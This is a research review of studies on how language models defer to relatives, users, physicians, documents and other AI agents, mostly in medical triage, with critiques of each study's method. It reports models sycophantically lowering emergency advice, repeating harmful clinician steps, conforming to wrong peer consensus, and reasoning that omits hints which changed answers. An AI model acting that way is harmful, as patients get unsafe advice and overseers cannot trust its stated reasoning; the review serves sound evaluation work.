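| ChatGPT Health | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Claude Opus 4.6's result on ketoacidosis is by far the strongest sign of deference to a relative in these tests. The model sent the patient to the emergency department every time without the relative's remark, but only once with it. This is a clear case, since a relative's opinion doesn't make ketoacidosis safe to leave for a day.

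Even with only eight runs per condition, chance is an unlikely explanation for this result. If the remark had no effect and 9 of the 16 answers were going to be "emergency" anyway, a split this uneven would occur about once in 700 tries. The asthma result is much weaker evidence, since a split of 5 to 2 or wider would occur by chance nearly a third of the time.

But there are too few runs to show how large the effect is, even for this one case. One success in eight is consistent with a true rate anywhere between almost zero and 53 per cent. GPT-5.2's perfect score is also uncertain, because a model that advised emergency care only 70 per cent of the time would still get eight out of eight about one time in seventeen.

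These results are even weaker evidence about other cases, since all 16 prompts describe one patient with one illness. They also don't show that Opus is generally more deferential than GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.2 ran with extended reasoning and Opus without it, and reasoning might have been enough to keep the remark from changing the answer. The larger replication let Opus reason but left out the remark. Testing Opus on a few dozen emergencies, with and without reasoning, would cost little and would do much to show whether the effect extends to other cases and whether reasoning prevents it.

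ChatGPT Health's asthma row also shows why it is risky to measure change from a single answer. Only the baseline answer was correct, and the other 15 variants all got level C. If this had been an edge case, all 15 would have counted as shifts, including 7 with no remark in the prompt. The edge cases as a group were steadier than that, with only 8 changes without the remark. Even so, a single unusual baseline could account for 8 of the 32 shifts counted with the remark.

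In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) report the only full rerun of the 960 prompts on another product. They used OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and is meant for doctors. The remark had no detectable effect, with an odds ratio of 1.08 and an interval from 0.62 to 1.88. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5 per cent of the emergencies, and it declined to give a level in 65 answers, all to symptoms-only prompts about less urgent cases. Two of the researchers, Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang, had also worked on the original study, so the two teams were not wholly separate.

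These results suggest that the effect depends on the system. The same sentences did not change the answers of OpenEvidence and GPT-5.2, but they shifted ChatGPT Health's answers in borderline cases and reversed Claude Opus 4.6's advice in one emergency. All of these systems date from early 2026 or before, and ChatGPT Health has probably changed since. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team plans to test updated versions and extend the work to children. Including children would be useful because the person typing is usually a relative when the patient is a child.

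### When patients play down their own symptoms

A patient can also play down her own symptoms, and a model that gives way to her shows user sycophancy. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, an open medical model, with simulated users who played symptoms down. The chatbots at first recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. When the user then made light of the symptoms without adding new medical facts, the chatbots lowered the urgency in the next turn and closed the conversation. In a version for Kenya, the advice initially stayed the same in only 2 of 9 scenarios. After a round of revision, the versions based on ChatGPT and MedGemma kept to their advice in all 9.

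The pressure in this result came after the chatbot had given its advice, whereas in the Mount Sinai prompts the relative speaks first. People often consult someone after getting an answer, and the 960 prompts don't cover natural second messages such as "I told my husband and he says I'm overreacting". The result also bears on parents who minimise a child's symptoms, because the opinion then comes from someone who is both the relative and the user.

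The largest simulation of mistaken patients also concerns their own beliefs. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) turned 1,273 medical exam questions into conversations. GPT-4o-mini played the patient. Another model played the doctor, talked with the patient for three rounds, and then chose one of four answers. In the standard condition, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased condition, the patient was convinced of a plausible wrong answer, stressed whatever supported it, and played down the rest.

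All six models did worse with the biased patient. GPT-4o fell from 82.3 to 73.8 per cent correct, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 72.8 to 65.8, and GPT-3.5 from 64.0 to 25.0, which is no better than guessing. Depending on the model, 46.7 to 81.0 per cent of the errors matched the patient's belief, whereas a third would match by chance with three wrong options. These models are well out of date, so the pattern is more informative than the percentages.

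These results don't measure deference to a third party, because the patient never passes on anyone else's opinion, and they don't cleanly measure sycophancy either. The patient changed what she emphasized as well as stating a belief, and the model had no other account of the case, so even an impartial doctor might have done worse. Zuo and colleagues describe their patient as unusually convinced compared with real patients.

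The simulation could easily compare sycophancy with deference. The patient could give the full neutral account every time and add one sentence, either "I'm sure it's a slipped disc" or "My sister is sure it's a slipped disc, but I have no idea."

Zuo and colleagues also tested remedies. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy with the biased patient by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Warning them about patient bias helped some models and harmed others, and making their word choice less random did not reliably help. The biggest gains came from having one model hold the conversation and then giving the transcript to o1-mini, a reasoning model, for the final answer. This raised accuracy with the biased patient by 10 to 39 points for five of the six models, but lowered it by 1 point for GPT-4o.

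Much of that gain came from OpenAI's o1-mini being better at the questions, since handing it the transcript also improved the results with neutral patients. A fairer measure is how far accuracy still fell with the biased patient. When o1-mini held the conversation itself, accuracy fell by 2.1 points. When it read another model's conversation with her, accuracy fell by between 5.5 and 14.8 points. With GPT-4o as the interviewer, the drop was 12.4 points, compared with GPT-4o's own drop of 8.5. The interviewers may have asked poorer questions after the patient steered them. They may also have agreed with her, in which case o1-mini was reading two speakers who favoured the wrong diagnosis, one of them apparently a doctor.

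## Testing with experts and earlier notes

Most tests with experts show that a physician's wrong opinion lowers a model's accuracy. But a wrong opinion would also lower the accuracy of a model that trusted physicians exactly as much as it should, and few published tests check whether a model trusts them more than that.

### Four ranks of endorser

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. After each question they added one line endorsing an answer without giving reasons, such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B". Each subject had four ranks of endorser, and each rank endorsed the correct answer in one prompt and a wrong answer in another.

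The table shows changes in the accuracy of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. The changes are in percentage points, measured from the 54.3 per cent the model got right with no endorsement.

| Endorser | Correct endorsement | Wrong endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
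| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

Wrong endorsements lowered scores more as the endorser's rank rose, but most of the increase came at the step to the highest rank. Gemma-2 shows the same jump, losing 3.8 points when a chief resident endorsed a wrong answer and 22.5 when a physician did. In algebra, rank made little difference to the small DeepSeek model, which lost 20.9 points when the endorser was a high-school student and 22.8 when it was a professor.

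A drop of 35.6 points sounds alarming, but it isn't clearly a fault in a model this weak. With the physician's opinion in the prompt, the model scores 92.4 per cent when the physician is right and 18.7 per cent when the physician is wrong. If physicians are right in a share *p* of cases, its overall accuracy is

92.4 × *p* + 18.7 × (1 − *p*),

which exceeds 54.3 once *p* is above about 0.48. A qualified physician should manage that on licensing questions, so this model does better by following physicians than by ignoring them. It could do better still by resisting where it has good reason to be sure. A model that got 95 per cent right unaided would have far less to gain from following, and the same drop would be much harder to defend.

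A correct endorsement from the first-year student lowered the model's accuracy by more than a wrong one did. Gemma-2 and Gemma-3-12B also lost 8 to 9 points when she endorsed the right answer, and gained slightly when she endorsed a wrong one. These models seem to treat her choice as a sign that the answer is wrong, which would make sense only if first-year students did worse than guessing. By contrast, Yao and colleagues found no endorsement that pushed a model away from the endorsed answer, even when it came from a stranger who is nearly always wrong.

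Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models remain susceptible despite their extended reasoning, but their method can't show this. They read each model's probabilities for the answer letters and generated no text, so the four reasoning models in the study produced no reasoning before answering. That probably explains some very low starting scores, such as 23.2 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on algebra questions with five options.

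Besides rank, a learned tone can also make a speaker sound like an expert. A hospital note usually has both stated credentials and a learned tone. *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* separates the two and reports that some models deferred more to the tone.

### Why an averaged direction failed

Two of the same researchers studied medical rank again in July 2026. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) tested three open models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on MedQA. They attributed the same wrong answer to a physician, a chief resident, a third-year student and a first-year student. When the physician suggested it, accuracy was 15 per cent in Llama-3.1, 29 per cent in Qwen3 and 34 per cent in Gemma-2. In Gemma-2, the chief resident's suggestions flipped 291 answers, compared with 117 for the third-year student's and 68 for the first-year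 student's.

Those accuracy figures are hard to turn into flip rates because Joswin and colleagues imply two different starting accuracies. They say the figures cover only questions the model answered correctly without a hint, which would make the starting accuracy 100 per cent and the flip rates 66 to 85 per cent. But they also give a starting accuracy of roughly 60 per cent. If that is the right comparison, about 43 to 75 per cent of the correct answers flipped.

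They then looked for the physician's influence inside the models. For each question *q*, they took the activation at the last position in the prompt, at the layer where the hinted answer overtakes the correct one, and calculated

v(*q*) = h(*q*, physician's hint) − h(*q*, no hint).

Adding v(*q*) to the activation from the prompt without a hint switched 63 to 82 per cent of answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average of v(*q*) across all questions switched at most 7 per cent, no more than a random vector did. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the models have no general "trust more" direction, and that this rules out simple vector-based remedies.

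The first half of this result is less informative than it looks, because adding v(*q*) to h(*q*, no hint) gives exactly h(*q*, physician's hint). The experiment therefore copies the whole activation from one run into the other, including the letter the model is about to give. The hinted letter varies from question to question, so averaging largely cancels it out. Whatever remains might well represent "a physician has endorsed something", but a prompt without a hint contains no endorsed answer for the model to follow.

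A second experiment avoids this problem by using prompts that contain an endorsed answer. Joswin and colleagues subtracted the first-year student's activation from the physician's and added the difference to prompts in which a student or resident gave the hint. Differences from single questions again lowered accuracy toward its level when a physician gave the hint, but the average difference had a negligible effect. This is better evidence against a general direction, at least at that layer and position.

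Other averaged directions have worked, though. Removing one reduced agreement with wrong sources in four of Kumar and Chopra's five open models. Mammen and colleagues derived theirs from writing style, using the difference between answers written like a professor's and answers written like a high-school student's. All the answers were correct and unlabeled. Subtracting this direction moved accuracy back toward its usual level when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. Mammen and colleagues don't report how this affected responses to correct endorsements, so the treated models may have ignored physicians' endorsements altogether.

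The choice of layer doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Joswin and colleagues used the 17th of Llama's 32 layers, which is within the middle third that Mammen and colleagues recommend. Mammen and colleagues also report that adding their direction made low-ranking endorsers much more persuasive, which Joswin and colleagues' averaged direction failed to do. One possible reason is that Mammen and colleagues derived their direction from writing style, whereas Joswin and colleagues used prompts that differed only in the endorser's stated rank. Model size may matter too. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) also found no usable averaged direction for giving in to a user's objections, whereas Kumar and Chopra used larger models.

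Joswin and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to read the correct letter from the model's activations on prompts without a hint. When the physician's hint changed the model's answer from right to wrong, the probe's accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to about 5 per cent, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But the probe may have learned to read the letter the model is about to give, which would be wrong in these cases even if the model still represented the correct answer elsewhere.

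One of their examples suggests that it does survive. The question describes a man with diabetes who has gone three days without insulin, and asks what his urine would contain. With the physician's hint, Gemma-2 still reasoned correctly that bicarbonate would be low, but then chose the physician's option, which lists it as high, so a reader could catch the mistake. In another example, Qwen3 had correctly linked the caramel smell of a newborn's nappies to maple syrup urine disease. After the physician suggested the treatment for a different disease, it attributed the smell to that disease instead, and its reasoning then matched its answer.

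Their paper also helps explain why Wang and colleagues found that a user's stated expertise made little difference. Wang's team paired expertise with question topics at random, so a novice in statistics might give an opinion on quantum computing. A cardiologist's view of a rash shouldn't count as much as her view of a heart tracing, so a test of whether stated expertise matters needs to match the expert's field to the question.

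### Users who call themselves experts

*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) is a benchmark of false claims made with authority, but the speaker is the user. It tests 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 fields, first on their own and then with a line endorsing a wrong option, such as "As an experienced physician, I am confident that option B is correct."

Their main measure, the follow rate, is the share of all questions on which the model gives the asserted answer, including those where it had already chosen that answer unprompted. The paper also reports counts for each type of response, so readers can calculate flip rates as well.

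| Model | Follow rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 0.8% |

GPT-5 followed the user on 47 questions, but on 35 of them it had picked the same wrong option before the user said anything. It flipped on only 10 of the 1,201 questions it first got right. The older GPT-4 flipped on 701 of 939, and its confidence in the answer the user asserted rose sharply.

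Susceptibility also varied by field. GPT-5 gave the asserted answer on 9 per cent of questions about global facts and on none of those about elementary mathematics. Celebi and colleagues suggest that models conform more where they are less certain. A model that weighed evidence properly would do that too, since a claim should count for more when the model knows little about the question.

These tests measure user sycophancy, and a good score doesn't predict resistance to quoted experts. A Grok model had a follow rate of 8 per cent on PARROT. In Kumar and Chopra's experiment, a later Grok model ignored a user who claimed expertise but deferred to a "verified source" note on most questions. The user in PARROT also never asserts the right answer, so the test can't measure how often a model accepts a correct claim. Two more versions of each question would fix both problems, one beginning "My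 doctor is confident that" and one in which the speaker is right.

### Whether the reasoning mentions the hint

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If every quoted opinion that changed an answer appeared in that reasoning, readers could spot deference without a controlled test.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether it mentioned the hint. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The rate for the professor hint alone may differ, because some of the other hints, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata, were nothing like an expert's opinion.

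In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used almost the same professor cue. Three reasoning models described its influence much more reliably than any of the ordinary models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chua and Evans also found signs that training with reward models makes such descriptions less faithful.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. All of these models are old, and current ones may disclose more or less. Still, the absence of the doctor from a model's reasoning is weak evidence that her opinion had no effect. Comparing answers with and without the opinion is the safer test. Disclosure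 also doesn't make deference any more justified, because a model that writes "the professor thinks D, so I will choose D" has disclosed its reason but may still have given the professor too much weight.

### False advice in discharge notes

The largest test with documents comes from a team that includes Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang, who also worked on the ChatGPT Health study. In work published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, they gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, the claims came from social media, from 300 invented cases that physicians had validated, and from real hospital discharge notes to which the team had added one false recommendation. One altered note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

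Each prompt had a neutral version and ten versions that supported the claim with a named fallacy, such as circular reasoning or a slippery slope. These are the main results from the journal article:

| Prompt | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Neutral wording, all sources | 31.7% |
| Neutral wording, discharge notes | about 46% |
| Neutral wording, social media | 8.9% |
| A senior clinician endorses the claim | 34.6% |
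| An appeal to popularity supports the claim | 11.9% |

Journalists focused on the gap between discharge notes and social media. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes it to the apparent authority of the source, and Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports that models trust doctors more than social media. But the two sources also contained different claims. The social media claims were already in circulation, so models may have been trained on text debunking them. The team invented the claims in the discharge notes and surrounded each with genuine clinical detail. The 37-point gap therefore combines the effect of the source with the effect of the claim. A tester could separate them by putting the cold-milk advice in a forum post and a popular myth in a discharge note.

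The clinician's endorsement is a fairer test of authority because the claim stays the same. It raised acceptance by only 2.9 points, which is much smaller than the effects of physicians in Joswin's study. The task may be the reason. The University of Nebraska Medical Center describes two tasks in the endorsement study, detecting misinformation in a recommendation and identifying a logical fallacy. Neither involved advising a patient. A model asked to look for errors may be less likely to accept anything in the prompt, including the senior clinician's endorsement. This could also explain why an appeal to popularity lowered acceptance by almost 20 points, since "everyone does this" is a familiar sign of a bad argument.

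A model that summarises a discharge note for a patient gets no such warning, and might pass on the cold-milk advice more often than these figures suggest, or less often if the patient's question led it to check the treatment more carefully. The study can't show which is more likely. It also can't show whether the models that caught the most errors would have rejected sound advice, because every prompt contained a false claim.

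Some press accounts give much smaller figures for the study. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) mentions nine models and more than one million prompts, numbers that may come from an earlier draft. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the press release from the researchers' institution, gives the paper a slightly different title from the published one, which is consistent with an earlier draft but doesn't prove there was one. The journal's figures are the ones to use.

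### When the user and a document disagree

Many chatbots search a database or the web and add what they find to the prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The retrieved text may contradict the user. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, tested which one models follow. They took passages from a reading-comprehension dataset, replaced the answer in each with another of the same type, such as a different person's name, and had a model reword the altered passage. They then put one version in the user's message and the other in the retrieved text.

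All six models were misled more often when the false passage came from the user, up to three times as often. Li and colleagues call this authority bias, treating the user as the authority, but in this report's terms it is closer to user sycophancy. Kumar and Chopra found the opposite in most of their models. Li and colleagues' six main models, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are several generations old. Kumar and Chopra also described their source as verified, while Li and colleagues described theirs only as information retrieved from a database.

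The wording of Li's prompt may account for part of the result. The user writes "Please read the following paragraphs and answer my questions" and then gives a passage, so a model that relies on that passage is doing what the user asked. Having the user ask for an answer from the database instead would show how much of the preference is due to trust and how much to following instructions.

The researchers had also deliberately made the two passages equally plausible, so the models had little basis for choosing between them. When the researchers asked five models which passage was more credible, and told them where each came from, the models chose correctly between 48.7 and 59.0 per cent of the time (guessing would give 50 per cent). They could understand the passages well enough, since they answered about nine questions in ten correctly when given only the correct passage.

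Real documents differ in quality, and a document's source is useful information. Yao (2026) reports in *AuthorityBench* that filtering retrieved pages by the authority of their source substantially improved answer accuracy. A remedy that taught models to ignore sources altogether would lose that benefit.

### Revising a judgement after new evidence

An old note does the most harm when new findings contradict it. If the user's record lists "breathlessness, anxiety-related" but her oxygen reading today is 91 per cent, a good model should rely on the reading. No large study tests exactly this, but Liam McCoy and colleagues tested something related using script concordance testing, a long-established exam format. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds new information. The test-taker judges how that information changes the likelihood of the diagnosis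 or the case for the treatment. The score depends on how well the answer agrees with a panel of experts.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a preprint, tests four models on a benchmark of 750 questions from ten datasets. GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6 per cent, and o1-preview, which reasons at length, scored 58.5. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. In the version published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, the best score rose to 67.8 per cent, according to the student newspaper *The Gateway*, and the models still scored below senior doctors.

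A total score here combines two opposite faults, so a low one doesn't show anchoring. According to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy concludes that advanced models often fail to update when patient information changes and that they overestimate the relevance of trivial details. The first fault would keep a model too close to an old diagnosis, and the second would move it away too easily.

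The format would adapt well to quoted opinions. A tester could ask each question as it stands, then ask it again with a line saying that last month's note gives the proposed diagnosis. If the new finding lowers the model's estimate by less when the note is included, the note has made the model harder to correct. Some of that difference could be legitimate, because a note from a careful examination is evidence. A third version should therefore say that the note's author hadn't examined the patient.

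Newer models have improved, but perhaps not enough to make this test unnecessary. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study in which 21 models did well with complete information but poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing. A model that struggles to list diagnoses itself may be more likely to take them from earlier notes. Epocrates, summarising the same study, calls the gains from reasoning models incremental. The study's data end in December 2025, so it doesn't cover the models of late 2026.

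### Second opinions after a clinician's diagnosis

A doctor who asks a model for a second opinion wants to know what she has missed. If the model repeats her list, she learns nothing even if the list is right, and she may become more confident without good reason.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians work through short cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some physicians saw the model's analysis first. Others wrote down three diagnoses and pasted them in with the case, and the system was instructed to analyse the case independently. The researchers later compared the lists in 58 cases, half from each group. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3 per cent of cases when the model went first, and in 48 per cent when it had already seen them. For recommended next steps, the figures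 were 24 and 52 per cent.

The diagnoses overlapped completely in 1 of 29 cases in one group and 14 of 29 in the other, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. The comparison may understate the effect, because physicians who saw the model's list first could have borrowed from it, raising the lower figure. The difference in next steps, 7 cases against 15, is much less certain. Everett and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial and call their findings hypothesis-generating.

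A much larger simulation by some of the same researchers had similar results. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test eight models in 21 versions, which differed mainly in how much they could reason. Each model first analysed a case alone, then saw it again with a clinician's reasoning and was again told to do its own analysis. The expert version of that reasoning included the correct diagnosis, while the misleading version left it out and recommended steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly take.

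Expert reasoning raised the share of lists containing the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. The researchers acknowledge that some of this gain is copying, since the expert reasoning included the diagnosis. Misleading reasoning lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, but by 29.8 in GPT-4o and hardly at all in Gemini 3 Pro. Some models lost less when they reasoned more. GPT-5's loss fell from 10.4 points without reasoning to between 1.7 and 4.4 at higher settings, and Qwen3's fell from 11.7 to 3.9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points, with no clear pattern.

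Physicians had also rated how much harm each of the misleading clinician's steps could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8 per cent of the steps that could lead to a patient's death, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1 per cent. Like flip rates, these figures need correcting, because a model may suggest a harmful step without seeing the clinician's reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39.0 per cent of the mildly harmful steps, but it would probably have suggested most of them anyway, since seeing the reasoning raised its overlap with those recommendations by about half a percentage point at most. GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34.2 points, so the clinician's reasoning was responsible for much of its repetition.

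In both studies the clinician is the user, so neither measures third-party deference directly. Lopez and colleagues call their finding "content steering", meaning that the clinician's suggestions turn up in the model's answer as though the model had reached them independently. The same could happen with a diagnosis in a referral letter, particularly in hospitals, where one note often copies its diagnosis from another. A small change to their prompts would be enough to test this, by moving the clinician's list into a letter and making the user a nurse who offers no opinion.

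The effect of this drift on patients is still unclear. In the trial, physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 3 points higher overall than those who gave their own diagnoses first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points higher. A more independent second opinion might explain that advantage, but so might seeing the model's answer from the start, since the model working alone scored higher than either group.

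## Testing with other AI agents

Another AI agent's opinion often reaches a model as a verdict without reasons, such as "low risk, checks passed". Researchers test how models respond to such verdicts by showing them other agents' wrong answers and counting how often the models give up correct ones. They usually call this conformity, after Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which volunteers judged the lengths of lines after hearing actors agree on a wrong answer.

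### Six agents who all agree

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, a benchmark built from 3,299 multiple-choice questions. A model first answers each question alone. It then answers last in a group of seven, after six scripted agents have all picked the same option without giving reasons, in lines such as "I'm going with (B)". Two further versions add five earlier questions to the prompt. In one, the six agents answer all five correctly and then give a wrong answer to the new question. In the other, they answer all five incorrectly and then give the correct answer to the new question. Nobody tells the model which answers were correct.

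| Model | Flip rate, agents wrong | Correct uptake, agents correct | Flip rate, agents wrong after five correct rounds | Flip rate, agents correct after five wrong rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 53.0% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3% | 98.7% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 14.7% | 35.9% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.2% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 73.5% |

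In the last column, models dropped a correct answer that all six agents had also given. An agent's record should affect how much a model trusts it, so some flips in the last two columns are justified. But Llama-3-70B had found the right answer on its own, and hearing the same answer from unreliable agents is a weak reason to abandon it.

Llama-3.1-70B has the lowest flip rate in the first column, but it was mostly giving the opposite of whatever the group said rather than answering independently. Its overall accuracy was 64.1 per cent alone, 73.7 per cent when the six agents were wrong, and 45.4 per cent when they were right. On one set of yes-or-no questions about following directions, it scored 96.7 per cent with wrong agents and 8.3 per cent with correct ones.

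Unanimity mattered in some models. When only three of the six agents agreed, Llama-3-70B's rate in the last column fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent, with much of the drop coming from the first dissenter. But in Qwen2-72B, a single dissenter raised the flip rate from about 30 to 40 per cent. BenchForm has no plain rerun, so it is unclear how many of these flips are due to chance.

### Misleading and correcting

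Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, report that agreement among peers misleads models more than it corrects them. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with six simulated peers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the flip rate was 62.9 per cent, against 15.6 per cent with a divided group. When all six were correct, uptake was 51.5 per cent, against 32.7 per cent with a divided group. Agreement on a wrong answer therefore added 47.3 percentage points to the flip rate, while agreement on the correct answer added 18.8 points to uptake.

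The comparison is lopsided, though, because the divided group favored the right answer. Three peers gave it, and the other three each picked a different wrong one. That split helps a model keep correct answers and fix wrong ones, so comparing against it makes the harm from a wrong group look larger and the benefit from a correct group look smaller.

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), a later experiment by two of the same researchers, used the same pool of questions with six small open models. It included a neutral baseline that only asked the model to check its answer. Opinions from six numbered people raised the flip rate from 10.3 per cent at baseline to 57.4 per cent, and correct uptake from 7.6 to 55.5 per cent. These models therefore followed the group about as readily when it was right as when it was wrong.

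Hu and Qu's main finding is that the models' flips depended little on the presence of a group. When the prompt omitted the people and just repeated the line "The answer is B" six times, the flip rate was 66.5 per cent, higher than with the people. Six neutral reminders to read the question carefully gave a flip rate of 19.7 per cent. With a panel of expert professors, the flip rate rose to 79.4 per cent, so the source has some effect, but most of the effect came from the asserted answer.

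They also compared one line repeated several times with several named speakers, using two of the models:

| Number of lines | Same line repeated | Different speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 81.4% | 68.6% |
| 6 | 74.7% | 62.7% |

Six speakers flipped fewer answers than a single unattributed line did. The right-hand column doesn't rise steadily and overtake the other, as it should if these models were counting independent opinions. The models have at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

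### How one error becomes a consensus

Suppose five agents check the breathless user's message in turn, and each can see the labels already on the file. The first skims the message, decides that a week of symptoms can't be acute, and writes "low risk". The second finds the case unclear and copies the first label. The third would have written "high risk", but it sees that two agents disagree and assumes it has misread something. The fourth and fifth see even more matching labels and go along with them. The agent that writes the reply then sees five matching labels that all rest on the first agent's judgement. Economists call this an information cascade. Each later agent would be right to defer if the earlier labels were independent judgements.

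This example uses invented numbers to show how much the copying matters. As before, 200 of 1,000 patients have an emergency, and urgent care is right when the chance of an emergency is above 5 per cent. An agent that reads the message by itself writes "low risk" for 30 per cent of emergencies and 90 per cent of harmless cases, so the likelihood ratio is one third. The table shows how many patients end up with five "low risk" labels.

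| How the labels arose | Emergencies | Harmless cases | Chance of an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate readings | 0.5 | 472 | 0.1% |
| One reading, copied four times | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| Later agents copy the first four times in five | 33 | 664 | 4.7% |

A single "low risk" label also leaves 60 emergencies among 780 patients, or 7.7 per cent. Five agents that copy one answer provide the same evidence as one agent, so the advice should stay urgent. A program that treats the five labels as independent readings applies the likelihood ratio five times, estimates the chance of an emergency at 0.1 per cent, and leaves all 60 patients with emergencies at home.

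The last row is probably closer to real systems, in which agents look at the case a little. Their consensus gives about as much evidence as one and a half separate readings. Dissent becomes very informative, because only an agent that read the message for itself could have disagreed. If one of the later agents writes "high risk" and the other four labels are "low risk", a majority vote would send the patient home, even though the chance of an emergency is about 28 per cent, which is higher than before any agent looked.

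The best evidence that language models form cascades comes from a song recommendation task with no right answers. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had populations of 720 agents take turns choosing and recommending songs based on their titles and lyrics. Each agent saw how many recommendations every song had so far. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and restarted each population from zero eight times. In nearly every model, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. The most popular songs also differed between runs.

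Human listeners in the original experiment also followed the counts, but in 15 of 16 runs their later choices moved back toward the songs people liked independently. The models' choices did not consistently move back. When the list was sorted by popularity, GPT-5's choices differed from its independent ones about as much as people's did, and most other models' choices differed more. The comparison is rough, because the people heard the music and the models only read lyrics. Errors of fact may also be easier to stop, because an agent can check a factual answer in a way it can't check a choice of song.

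### Whether the label matters

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions and attributed the same answers to friends, human experts or other language models. On a reading-comprehension set, the four models got 10 to 12 per cent of the questions wrong with no opinion in the prompt. This rose only to 16.0 per cent when nine language models had endorsed the wrong answer, but to 36.5 per cent when nine experts had. Friends had much the same effect as language models.

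When one expert and one language model disagreed and the tested model changed its answer, it sided with the expert 91 per cent of the time. With a friend in place of the expert, it sided with the friend only 40 per cent of the time. So models respond to the word "expert" rather than preferring people to machines in general.

Agents may still give extra weight to peers like themselves. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3 per cent of the time when the peers had no label, 17.4 per cent when they were labelled as AI assistants like the model, and 11.8 per cent when they were labelled as human. The rate was 16.4 per cent for peers from the model's own family and 6.9 per cent for GPT models. Even meaningless colour labels had an effect, with a rate of 16.4 per cent for peers of the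 model's own colour and 4.2 per cent for peers of the other colour.

Favouring models from one's own family is hard to defend as a way of weighing evidence, because those models are more likely to share the same blind spots. However, the effects are small compared with those of an expert panel. Asking the models to reason first halved the unlabelled rate to 6.7 per cent and removed most of the differences between groups.

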